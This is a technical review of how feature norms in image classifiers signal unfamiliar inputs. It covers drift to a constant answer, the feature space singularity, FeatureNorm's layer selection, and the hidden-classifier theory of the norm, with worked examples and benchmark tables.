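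If a classifier gives the same probabilities for every input, its average cross-entropy loss on the training set is lowest when each class's probability equals its share of that set. Suppose a training set has 700 cats, 200 dogs and 100 foxes. Always answering 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives an average loss of 0.80, compared with 1.10 for one third each and 0.97 for 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

A network can produce this answer through its biases. If the biases are the logarithms of the class shares, a zero feature vector gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the feature vector of a dog picture points in a direction that adds half the vector's norm to the dog logit and nothing to the other logits. As the picture gets noisier and the vector shorter, the prediction changes as follows.

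| Feature norm | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The norm falls steadily, but the confidence drops from 0.97 to 0.52 and then rises to 0.70 as the answer switches from dog to cat. The effect is worse when the classes are more uneven. If 95% of the scans used to train a medical classifier were healthy, a classifier that drifted to the constant answer would label an unrecognisable scan healthy with 95% confidence. A low norm could then be a sign that the scan is unfamiliar, despite the high confidence. When the classes are equally common, the constant answer gives them equal probabilities, so the norm and the confidence fall together.

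Kang and colleagues tested the pattern on eight datasets, including photographs, medical images, faces and product reviews. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier's score was 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable and 1 if it could separate them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the best constant answer in nearly every comparison.

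The pattern also held for networks that predict a number, such as a person's age, along with a margin of error. If such a network had to give the same answer for every input, its best choice would be the average of the training values with a wide margin. The predicted margin grew on unfamiliar inputs. A general shrinking of outputs could explain why a classifier's probabilities even out, but it would not explain this growing margin.

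Some of the evidence is weaker than the overall trend suggests. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews in the unfamiliar set to strengthen the shift. Networks tend to be less confident about inputs they misclassify, so this choice favours the hypothesis. They also acknowledge a flaw in the unfamiliarity score. A test set containing only one ordinary kind of training image would be easy to distinguish from the full training set, even though the network had learned such images well.

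### Why the vectors shrink from layer to layer

A layer's weights respond strongly to some directions and weakly to others. If a layer passes on only the first entry of its input, the vector (5, 0) keeps its full length of 5, (3, 4) shrinks from length 5 to 3, and (0, 5) shrinks to zero. Training aligns familiar images with the directions that each layer passes on. Unfamiliar images are less aligned with these directions, so their vectors lose more length. If each layer kept 60% as much of an unfamiliar image's length as of a familiar one's, the unfamiliar image's vector would be only 13% as long as the familiar one's after four layers. The output would then depend mostly on the biases, which do not vary with the image.

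Kang and colleagues checked each step of this mechanism in a network for handwritten digits, which they rotated, and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, to which they added noise. The signal in the later layers weakened as the rotation or noise increased, and it weakened more in deeper layers. A smaller share of each vector also lay in the directions the next layer responded to most strongly. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output that closely matched the best constant answer.

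The same trends appeared in a larger ImageNet network tested on sketches and other artistic versions of its classes, and in networks with and without the common normalisation steps that rescale activations between layers. The mechanism fits the familiarity hypothesis well, since a vector outside the directions a layer responds to lacks the features the layer has learned to detect.

The mathematical support is more limited. The theory covers classifiers with two classes, no biases and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. It assumes that inputs have a length of at most 1, that training takes infinitely small steps, and that the network fits every training example. Under these conditions, Kang and colleagues argue, the weights of a deep, wide network respond mainly to a single direction in each layer. If the part of an unfamiliar input along that direction has an average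 length of at most ε in any layer, the average size of the final output is at most roughly:

C₀ · (ε + C₂^(−1/L) · √((L + 1)/L))

L is the number of layers, and C₀ and C₂ are constants. As L grows, the second term in the brackets approaches 1. The theorem guarantees only that the output is at least 1 for the training examples, so it does not prove that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller outputs than familiar ones. The measurements are better evidence for that claim than the bound is.

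Kang and colleagues add a single bias to the last layer and show that it is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. This bias matches the best constant answer only if the classes occur in the same proportions near the boundary as in the whole training set. If 90% of the examples belonged to one class but those near the boundary were evenly split, the bias would be zero and the network's predictions would move towards equal probabilities.

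### Unfamiliar inputs that lengthen the vector

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions. They altered digit images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. The altered images were easy to distinguish from ordinary digits, but their vectors were longer at every layer and their predictions were further from the constant answer. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted that such attacks could hide a new object by activating familiar features.

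The other exception arose without an attacker, in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. When Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, the network followed the usual pattern. When they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture, the norm grew with the amount of noise and the network predicted higher ages. They suggest that the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles. If so, the noise made the picture less familiar as a whole but activated a feature the network had learned.

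In a ReLU network with no biases, doubling every number in the input doubles every logit, so the norm can grow without limit as inputs get larger, and confidence can grow with it. Kang and colleagues' theory excludes this by capping the input's length. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks without layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input, some training set will always make the predictions pathologically large. Adding a single layer-normalisation layer is enough to keep them bounded. This result does not contradict the drift that Kang and colleagues saw without normalisation, because it concerns the worst training set, not a typical one.

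*Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts that both behaviours occur and attributes the difference to the network's design and the kind of input. It adds that drift to a constant may be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling answer than an absurdly large one. If an age estimator returned 35 for every unreadable photograph, the error could go unnoticed for a long time.

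Engineers can make the constant answer safer by changing what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues gave a classifier a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. A network trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the images became less familiar, and it got a higher reward on them than an ordinary classifier that always named a class. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the ordinary classifier could also have declined whenever its confidence was below 80%, the break-even point for these rewards.

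### A common meeting point for unfamiliar images

If unfamiliar inputs lose their signal and leave only the biases, their feature vectors should end up in nearly the same place. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already observed this in networks for digits, photographs and faces. They called the meeting point the feature space singularity and used the distance from it as a familiarity score:

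score = ‖f − f*‖

Averaging the network's feature vectors for images of random noise gives the point f*. The score is the distance from f*, so it equals the feature norm if f* is the origin. Otherwise the two can rank images differently. Suppose f* is (3, 0). An unfamiliar image at (3, 0.2) has a norm of 3.0 but a distance of only 0.2, while a familiar image at (1, 1) has a norm of 1.4 and a distance of 2.2. Only the distance correctly ranks the familiar image higher.

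Huang and colleagues argue that the feature vectors of unfamiliar images meet near their starting point because training moves them little. Before training, all images produce nearly the same vector. Each training step changes the weights to suit the training images, which also moves the vectors of other images, but less so if they are less similar to the training images. In Kang and colleagues' account, the trained biases determine the meeting point, which could be far from the starting point. Huang and colleagues' plots support their own account for a small digit network, where pictures of clothing stayed near the initial point while the digits moved away.

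In a network trained on celebrity faces, the images closest to the meeting point showed no face. Poor pictures of faces lay further out, and clear ones lay furthest. Distance from the meeting point therefore reflected both familiarity and image quality, and it was impossible to tell from a middling score which was lacking. This pattern resembles the cluster of unrecognisable faces that Deng and colleagues found later.

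The distance detected unfamiliar images well in most tests. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, its AUROC was 99.5%, compared with 89.9% for the softmax baseline. In separating web photographs of celebrities from lower-quality video frames, its AUROC was 86.7%, compared with 60.0% for the baseline. The distance was less effective on faces that people had labelled as blurry, where its AUROC was 78.3% and the baseline's was 71.7%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the labels were unclear or that natural blur is harder to detect than artificial blur.

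These figures overstate what a deployed detector could achieve. The score combined distances from all the network's layers, and Huang and colleagues chose each layer's weight using 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images from each test. An operator would not normally have examples of the unfamiliar images in advance.

The Mahalanobis distance had the same advantages in their comparison, and its AUROC of 99.1% on the house numbers was far better than its results in Dietterich and Guyer's tests. On the harder task of rejecting other ImageNet photographs with a network trained on dog breeds, its AUROC fell to 83.3%, below the softmax baseline's 88.5%. Dietterich and Guyer's first prediction therefore seems to hold for new objects in similar photographs, but not for images that differ in basic appearance.

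House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs had different distances from the meeting point in every layer. Dogs and other ImageNet subjects had similar distances in the early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, and differed from each other only in the deeper layers.

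## FeatureNorm: which layer's norm separates familiar from unfamiliar images

Yu and colleagues looked for a way to use only the training images to find a single layer whose norm would separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Huang and colleagues instead used examples of the unfamiliar images to weight all of a network's layers. Yu and colleagues started from reports that the norm reflects the quality of a face photograph, or what they call the network's level of awareness of an input. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that unfamiliar images had large norms in the last block of layers and were hard to tell from familiar ones there. One block earlier, the unfamiliar images had smaller norms and the two groups separated well.

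### Measuring the norm inside the network

A block is a small group of layers that repeats throughout a network. In residual networks such as ResNet, each block adds the result of its calculations to its input. In the older VGG design, Yu and colleagues count each convolutional layer and its activation function as a block. A block outputs a feature map with many channels. Each channel is a small grid of numbers that measure how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image.

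FeatureNorm turns the feature map into one number. It replaces negative entries with zero, takes the L2 norm of each channel, and averages these norms over the M channels:

aᵢ = √( Σ max(zᵢ(w, h), 0)² )

FeatureNorm = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_M) / M

Here zᵢ(w, h) is the entry of channel i at position (w, h), and the sum runs over all positions. Suppose a block has two channels with four positions each. The first contains 3, −2, 4 and 0, so its norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The second contains 1, −5, 0 and 0, so its norm is 1. The FeatureNorm is the average of the two norms, which is 3. The −2 and −5 have no effect because Yu and colleagues treat a negative entry as a sign that the channel's pattern is absent.

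A ResNet averages each channel to get its feature vector, which loses some information that the norm keeps. A channel containing 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as one containing four 1s, but their norms are 4 and 2. FeatureNorm therefore gives more weight to a pattern that appears strongly in one place than to one that appears faintly everywhere.

### Choosing a block with scrambled images

Yu and colleagues create substitutes for unfamiliar images by cutting each training image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces. The scrambled image keeps the colours and textures of the original but loses the shape of the object. They chose these images because they think the hardest unfamiliar images are those that look similar to the training data but show something else.

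For each block, the method divides the FeatureNorm of every training image by that of its scrambled copy and averages the results. This average is the NormRatio, and the detector uses the block where it is highest. The ratio makes blocks comparable even though their feature maps differ in size and scale.

An invented example with two images and two blocks shows how the choice works, and how it could go wrong.

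| Block | Image 1: original, scrambled | Image 2: original, scrambled | NormRatio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 1 | 10, 5 | 2.00 |
| Y | 9, 7 | 11, 8 | 1.33 |

The procedure picks block X. However, a detector compares all images with the same threshold, and in block X the second scrambled image has a higher norm than the first original. In block Y, a threshold of 8.5 separates all the originals from the scrambled copies. The NormRatio ignores how much the norms vary from one image to the next. Still, in the networks where Yu and colleagues compared NormRatio with detection performance, the blocks with the highest NormRatio were also the best detectors.

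The procedure chose the same block in all five training runs of each CIFAR-10 network. All the chosen blocks were near the end of the network. The procedure chose the second-to-last block in three of the six networks and the last block in two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and MobileNetV3, so the last block is not always a poor choice.

### Results on six networks

The main competing method was ReAct, which caps every entry of the feature vector at a fixed limit before computing the energy score. With a limit of 3, the vector (1, 2, 9) becomes (1, 2, 3). The cap is meant to counter the few abnormally large activations that unfamiliar images often produce, which inflate the logits. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, found that ReAct worked best when 90% of activations on familiar images fell below the limit.

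The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, over six sets of unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. WRN28 is a wide residual network with 28 layers.

| Training data | Network | Energy | ReAct | FeatureNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 29.66 | 34.47 | 25.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN28 | 28.65 | 86.22 | 13.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 46.46 | 47.15 | 39.34 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 58.41 | 31.43 | 35.45 |
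| ImageNet | VGG16 | 53.53 | 98.88 | 27.55 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV3 | 61.61 | 55.66 | 35.64 |

FeatureNorm had the lowest FPR95 of the methods tested on every network except ResNet50, where ReAct and one other method did better. On VGG11, its AUROC was slightly lower than the energy score's (91.2% against 91.7%).

Yu and colleagues' main result is a relative reduction in FPR95 of up to 52.77% on CIFAR-10, where the rate on WRN28 fell from 28.65% to 13.53%, or 15 percentage points. The corresponding relative reduction on ImageNet is 48.53%, a drop of 26 points on VGG16.

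ReAct's very poor result on WRN28 may come from how Yu and colleagues set it up. They report that it wrongly accepted 98.3% of house numbers, whereas *EOOD* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports 15.9% on the same type of network. The two studies give identical softmax results for that test, so the networks probably do not explain the difference. The headline comparison is unaffected because it uses the energy score as the runner-up.

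### Plain images, busy images and familiar ones

The averages don't show the large differences between test sets. Yu and colleagues attribute many of them to visual complexity, meaning how much fine detail an image contains. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 are collections of scenes. The table shows FeatureNorm's FPR95 on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Unfamiliar images | Complexity compared with CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | WRN28 | VGG11 |
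|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | lower | 7.1 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Textures | lower | 31.2 | 14.2 | 24.6 |
| LSUN, cropped | lower | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| LSUN, resized | higher | 27.1 | 8.1 | 71.2 |
| iSUN | higher | 26.0 | 6.0 | 62.8 |
| Places365 | similar | 62.5 | 48.7 | 65.3 |

The two LSUN rows use images from the same collection of scenes, and neither set shows the objects in CIFAR-10's classes. Cropping keeps a small, often plain part of the picture, while resizing shrinks the whole scene to 32 by 32 pixels. With VGG11, this difference raised the share of wrongly accepted images from 3.4% for cropped images to 71.2% for resized ones.

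The early blocks respond to edges and textures, so a busy image produces a large norm there whether or not it shows a known object. Later blocks respond to larger shapes and parts of objects. Yu and colleagues measured the norm in each block and found that the norm of the resized LSUN images started above that of the familiar images and fell in the deeper blocks. The norm of the house numbers stayed low in every block except the last. Yu and colleagues argue that VGG11 and ResNet18 have too few deep blocks to remove the effect of busy detail, while WRN28 has enough.

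FeatureNorm measures more than complexity. If it measured only complexity, WRN28 would treat the resized LSUN and iSUN images as more familiar than CIFAR-10's own, but it rejected more than 90% of both. Scrambled training images also have lower norms in the chosen blocks than the originals, even though they contain the same detail plus new edges where the pieces meet.

The fairest tests use unfamiliar images that are about as complex as the training images. These are Places365 for CIFAR-10 and two sets of scenes, SUN and PLACES, for ImageNet. FeatureNorm's AUROC on these sets ranged from 82% to 94% across the six networks, so the norm keeps much of its signal when complexity is similar. However, FeatureNorm often did worse than other scores. On ResNet18 with Places365, its FPR95 (lower is better) was 62.54%, compared with 60.70% for the softmax baseline and 43.67% for the energy score. The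 unfamiliar sets also match the training data only in average complexity. A stricter test would group images by complexity, for instance by compressed file size, and compare familiar and unfamiliar images within each group.

Complexity also affects which familiar images a detector rejects. Yu and colleagues found that plain and low-quality images had low FeatureNorms in VGG16, so the familiar images wrongly rejected would probably be mostly pictures like an aeroplane against a clear sky or a blurred dog. Several high-scoring "unfamiliar" images contained ImageNet objects, including a king penguin and a honeycomb, so some apparent errors were mistakes in the test sets.

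### The last block and batch normalisation

The large norms in the last block don't fit the pattern Kang and colleagues described, in which unfamiliar images lose more of their signal at each layer. Yu and colleagues connect these norms with overconfidence, which would agree with Park and colleagues' view that the last layer's norm measures confidence. Yu and colleagues also suspect that the order of the steps within each block contributes to the large norms.

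Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel using averages from the training images. ResNet blocks apply a convolution, then batch normalisation, then ReLU, while WRN28 applies batch normalisation, then ReLU, then a convolution. Yu and colleagues argue that a ResNet block therefore adds only positive numbers or zeros to its input, which increases the norm even for unfamiliar images. In WRN28, the convolution comes last and can produce negative numbers that cancel part of the input.

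This account simplifies the standard ResNet block, which adds the batch-normalised values to its input before the final ReLU, so those values can also be negative. In an earlier draft, Yu and colleagues instead argued that normalising an unfamiliar image with the training images' averages produces unusually large values.

Their experiment is more convincing than either explanation. They built a ResNet18 with WRN28's layer order and trained it on CIFAR-10. The average FPR95 fell from 25.67% to 21.03%, with the largest improvements on Places365 (62.54% to 49.30%) and iSUN (26.02% to 14.62%). On textures it rose from 31.18% to 36.89%. Layer order therefore matters most for detailed images. It accounts for less than half of the gap to WRN28's 13.53%. WRN28 is also deeper and wider, and was trained for twice as long.

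### Putting the chosen norm into other scores

Yu and colleagues also replaced the feature vector's norm in each logit with the norm from the chosen block, leaving the angles unchanged, and computed the usual scores from the new logits. One of these scores, ODIN, raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters the image before measuring confidence. The table gives the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10, in percent, before and after the replacement.

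| Network | Softmax | ODIN | Energy | FeatureNorm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.63 → 35.56 | 29.14 → 15.99 | 29.66 → 17.59 | 25.67 |
| WRN28 | 41.49 → 38.38 | 29.22 → 23.71 | 28.65 → 24.01 | 13.53 |
| VGG11 | 64.77 → 56.57 | 47.52 → 35.62 | 46.46 → 35.42 | 39.34 |

Every score improved. On ResNet18 and VGG11, ODIN and the energy score did better with the new norm than FeatureNorm did alone, so the angles contained information about familiarity that the norm lacked. On WRN28, where the norm was already a strong detector, adding the angles made detection worse than using the norm alone. An operator would need to know which case applies, and Yu and colleagues offer no way to tell without unfamiliar images.

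### Later tests of similar scores

Hassan and colleagues provide the closest independent check, though they did not test FeatureNorm itself. They took the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each channel in the last feature map, capped very large values and added up the results. They used each sum as a separate familiarity score. The sum of the means is close to the L1 norm of the ordinary feature vector. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

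| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: house numbers | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: Places365 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: average of six sets | ResNet-50, ImageNet: average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 44.3 | 41.4 | 35.5 | 57.5 |
| Sum of means | 29.8 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 39.4 |
| Sum of standard deviations | 5.6 | 56.3 | 18.8 | 46.4 |
| Sum of maximums | 5.4 | 54.9 | 17.4 | 46.4 |

The three sums' strengths and weaknesses match Yu and colleagues' results. All three did better than the energy score on house numbers and worse on Places365. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary feature norm was a poor detector, but the peaks of the same feature map worked well. The good result for peaks is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that the last block separates images poorly, since FeatureNorm also emphasises peaks. The cap on large values or differences in training might explain the discrepancy. On ImageNet,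 the order reversed and the sum of means was best. Its result was close to the 35.45% that Yu and colleagues obtained for FeatureNorm on the same type of network.

Hassan and colleagues also compared the four stages of ResNet-50, each made up of several blocks, and found that only the last stage separated familiar from unfamiliar images well. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' choice of the second-to-last block, which belongs to that stage.

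Newer methods outperform both FeatureNorm and ReAct on ResNet-50. In Hassan and colleagues' tests on the same four sources of unfamiliar images, ReAct had an average FPR95 of 30.8%. SCALE, which multiplies the feature vector by a factor based on how much of its total lies in the largest entries, averaged 21.9%. Multiplying ReAct's score by the sum of means lowered ReAct's average to 17.0%, so the information in the norm is still useful alongside a strong method.

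These rankings may not hold for harder images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on unfamiliar images taken from ImageNet's own validation set. Methods that reshape activations or weights, as ReAct does, were the weakest group, and no combination of network and detector had an FPR95 below 64.4%. Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests used house numbers, textures and scenes but no new kinds of animal or vehicle, so they provide little evidence about such near-OOD images.

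### Other ways to choose a layer

Yang and colleagues kept the jigsaw images but replaced the norm with conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain a block's input remains once its output is known. The best block again came before the last one. In WRN28 it was the tenth of twelve, one before the block Yu and colleagues chose, whether the puzzles were 2×2, 3×3 or 4×4.

The study does not include FeatureNorm, but many of its baseline results are identical to Yu and colleagues', so a rough comparison is possible. On WRN28, FeatureNorm had a lower FPR95 than conditional entropy on all four test sets that the studies share. On VGG11, FeatureNorm was better on house numbers and textures, but conditional entropy was far better on the busy scenes, with an FPR95 of 21.5% against 62.8% on iSUN. VGG11 therefore contained usable information about those images that the norm did not capture.

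Other researchers have looked for the best layer in newer networks, using confidence or other scores instead of the norm. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (*Mysteries of the Deep*, 2025) compared layers in seven families of image models. Replacing the last layer with a single earlier one gave small and inconsistent gains at best. Averaging the confidence from several layers helped more, particularly in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They chose the combination of layers whose scores on familiar images were most concentrated, as measured by entropy. For one version of CLIP, this reduced the average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%, although on SUN it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

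Much of the gain may come simply from using several layers. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) reports that even random combinations of CLIP's layers lowered FPR95 by more than 12 points on most test sets, with smaller and less stable gains on SUN and Places. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) found that adding earlier layers improved detection of far-OOD images up to a point, but did not improve detection of near-OOD images and sometimes worsened it.

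The best depth also depends on the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that layers 16 and 21 of DINOv2, a 24-layer image model, located unfamiliar regions of a picture better than the early layers or the last one. *DUO* (2026), which detects unfamiliar images with an image generator, selects the layer using only familiar images, and the selected layer differs between CIFAR-100 and house numbers.

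*Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that early layers worked best on microscope images of tissue and middle layers on brain scans. Jigsaw images could be a poor guide for tissue because, while shuffling a brain scan destroys its anatomy, tissue has no fixed layout and a shuffled image may look much like another ordinary sample.

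## The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

To explain why the norm separates familiar from unfamiliar images, Park and colleagues propose that each hidden layer contains its own simple classifier, and that the layer's L1 norm is roughly that classifier's largest logit. If so, familiar images have large norms for the same reason that they get confident predictions, and the norm should have the same weaknesses as confidence for detecting unfamiliar images.

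### Keeping only the signs of the weights

The derivation starts with a network without biases, in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies ReLU. For any one image, ReLU has the same effect as multiplying each unit's value by 1 or 0. Everything between a hidden layer and the class scores then reduces to a single matrix:

z = C · a

Here a is the hidden layer's feature vector and z is the vector of logits. C is the product of all the later weight matrices, leaving out the units that ReLU has switched off. It has one row per class and one column per feature. For earlier layers, C varies between images because different images switch off different units. For the last hidden layer, C is the fixed weight matrix that produces the logits.

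The hidden classifier keeps only the signs of C. Positive weights become +1 and all others −1, so each feature's full value is either added to or subtracted from a class's score. For an image with features (3, 0, 2, 0), three invented classes might have these scores.

| Class | Weights in C | Logit | Signs | Hidden logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.9, −0.3, 0.4, −0.7 | 3.5 | +, −, +, − | 5 |
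| Horse | −0.5, 0.8, −0.2, 0.6 | −1.9 | −, +, −, + | −5 |
| Donkey | −0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.7 | −, −, +, + | −1 |

Both classifiers choose the zebra, but discarding the sizes of the weights can cause mistakes. If the donkey's first weight were 0.1, its real logit would be 0.5, but its hidden logit would be 5, tied with the zebra's. Park and colleagues prove that the hidden classifier gives the right answer if the correct class has a plus sign for every active feature and a minus sign for every inactive one, and the sign vector of every wrong class is more than 90 degrees from the feature vector.

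### When the norm equals the largest logit

The zebra's hidden logit is 3 − 0 + 2 − 0 = 5, and the L1 norm of the features is 3 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 5. The two agree because both active features count for the zebra. For a class k with signs bₖ, the theorem limits how far apart they can be:

0 ≤ ‖a‖₁ − bₖ · a ≤ ‖a‖∞ · ‖sign(a) − bₖ‖₁

Here ‖a‖∞ is the largest entry of the feature vector, and sign(a) is +1 for active features and −1 for inactive ones. The last factor adds 2 for every feature where bₖ and sign(a) differ. If they agree on every feature, the right-hand side is zero and the norm equals the class's hidden logit. That logit is also the largest, since no hidden logit can exceed the norm.

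If the zebra's signs were (+, −, −, −) instead, its hidden logit would be 3 − 2 = 1. This is 4 below the norm, while the bound would allow a gap of 3 × 2 = 6. With ReLU features, the exact gap is twice the total activation of the features that count against the class. Inactive features add nothing to the gap, so the norm can equal the hidden logit even when some signs do not match.

Much of this is arithmetic, because the L1 norm is always the largest total that any choice of plus and minus signs can give. Experiments are needed to show whether training aligns the signs. Park and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. The hidden classifiers became more accurate and more confident, while the sign mismatch and the gap between the norm and the hidden confidence shrank. They saw similar trends on house numbers and handwritten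 digits, with and without biases. These networks divided their final output by its length, so the loss could not fall simply because the vectors grew.

The L1 norm still does not match the hidden classifier's confidence exactly. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the confidence detected unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 92.4% for the norm. Subtracting the features that count against the chosen class, rather than adding them as the norm does, therefore improved detection.

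### What the theorem assumes about unfamiliar images

The theorem holds for any image, so it doesn't by itself explain why unfamiliar images have shorter vectors. A corollary explains this under a strong condition. If the unfamiliar image's largest hidden logit plus the theorem's upper bound on the gap for that logit's class is still below the largest hidden logit of every familiar image, then the unfamiliar image has a smaller norm than all of them.

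The condition already assumes that the hidden classifier has low confidence on unfamiliar images, and the corollary only extends this to the norm. Park and colleagues support the assumption with results from learning theory, but these hold under regularity conditions that a trained network may not meet. In many large ImageNet classifiers, unfamiliar images do not have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones.

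Low hidden confidence does not by itself guarantee a small norm, because an image can mix features of rival classes. For example, an unfamiliar image with features (2, 2, 2, 2) activates the zebra and horse features equally, so both hidden logits are zero. Its norm is 8, well above the zebra photograph's 5. The bound on the gap is also 8, so the corollary's condition fails.

Such mixtures may be uncommon. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports that unfamiliar images activate the core features of the class the network assigns them to and barely activate those of other classes. The activation of the assigned class's core features is consistently weaker than for familiar images. These results support the assumption on average, although deliberate attacks on the network are an exception.

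The theory explains why norm and confidence often rise and fall together, but not why confidence is low for something new. Dietterich and Guyer's idea of missing features offers a reason, since a new object that lacks a class's expected features adds little to that class's logit. Biases also complicate the theory. Park and colleagues show that biases add a separate term to the logits, and assume that training does not rely mainly on this term. Kang and colleagues found that biases can dominate the output for unfamiliar inputs, in which case the real classifier may be confident even though the norm is low.

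### Five ways to label the same photographs

The derivation does not depend on what the classes mean, so the norm should work with any labels that the network learns to tell apart. To test this, Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five labelling schemes. Each network had a projection head, a small network between the feature extractor and the output, and they measured the L1 norm in the head's hidden layer. They compared the norms of unfamiliar images with those of the training images, and then with those of unseen CIFAR-10 test images.

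| Labels | Separated unfamiliar images from training images? | From test images too? |
|---|---|---|
| True classes | yes | yes |
| One class per image, with augmentation | yes | yes |
| One class per image, without augmentation | yes | no |
| Two labels assigned at random | yes | no |
| The same label for every image | no | no |

Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of each image, so a class built from one photograph contains many versions of it. The second and third schemes differ only in augmentation, which makes them the cleanest comparison. To recognise the altered copies, the network has to learn features that small changes don't remove, and those features also appear in new photographs of similar things.

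A network trained on random labels can only memorise which label goes with each image. Its feature norms are then large for the images it has memorised, and a new picture of a dog gets little increase in norm from resembling the dogs in the training set. A large norm can therefore mean that the network was trained on that particular image, rather than that it has learned to recognise that kind of image. An engineer who checks a detector only on training images could mistake memorisation for general learning.

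The single-label network could lower its loss by giving every image the same answer, so training did not push it to learn useful features. Park and colleagues conclude that the norm separates unfamiliar images from training images if and only if the network learns to distinguish classes. That is a broad conclusion to draw from five labelling schemes tested with one network design and one dataset.

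Later work supports the claim that true labels are unnecessary. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and SimSiam, two methods that learn from altered copies of images without using labels. Norms were slightly lower for CIFAR-10 test images than for training images, and much lower for CIFAR-100 images. When the networks trained on CIFAR-100 instead, CIFAR-10 images had the much lower norms. Both datasets contain small photographs of similar objects, so this is a harder test than house numbers. But a difference in typical norms does not show how many individual images a threshold would sort correctly.

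### Activation entropy

Park and colleagues looked for another property that does not depend on the meaning of the labels, and chose how evenly each unit switches on and off. If a unit is active for a share p of the familiar images, its activation entropy is:

H = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

A unit that is active for half the images has the maximum entropy, 0.69. One that is active for 10% of them has an entropy of 0.33, and one that is active for all or none of them has an entropy of zero.

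The hidden classifier suggests why training on more than one class should raise average entropy. A unit that counts as evidence for zebras and against horses should be on for zebra photographs and off for horse photographs, so it varies across the dataset. With a single label, every image pushes the units towards the same pattern. As expected, average entropy rose under the four schemes with more than one class, while nearly all images produced the same pattern of active units in the single-label network.

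In the first four networks, entropy also correlated strongly with the norm's AUROC. But the data points came from successive stages of the same training runs. Both quantities rise as a network learns, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Entropy grew most in the deeper layers, where detection was also best, so Park and colleagues use the last hidden layer. Yu and colleagues, however, had found that an earlier block worked better in some networks.

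### Dividing the norm by the number of active units

Training makes some units respond to a familiar image and switches others off. The units that are off add nothing to the L1 norm. Park and colleagues found that familiar images have fewer active units than unfamiliar ones, and they add this information with the negative-aware norm (NAN):

NAN = ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₀

The denominator ‖a‖₀ is the number of units with a value above zero. With ReLU features, NAN is therefore the average value of the active units.

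| Features | L1 norm | Active units | NAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 2, 0) | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1.5, 1, 1.5) | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The L1 norm does not distinguish the first two vectors, but NAN gives the first twice the score of the second. NAN also ranks the zebra photograph in the first row above the mixed image in the last row, while the plain norm ranks them incorrectly.

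The division can also remove useful information. In the earlier example, a zebra activated five features at a strength of 2, and an okapi activated only two of them at the same strength. Their L1 norms are 10 and 4, but NAN is 2 for both. If a new object differs only by lacking some features, its L1 norm is lower but its NAN is unchanged.

Dietterich and Guyer found about ten active features for known classes and six for new ones, which seems to contradict the idea that familiar images have fewer active units. But they counted only activations above 1, while NAN counts all those above zero. Both results can hold if unfamiliar images activate many units weakly and few strongly.

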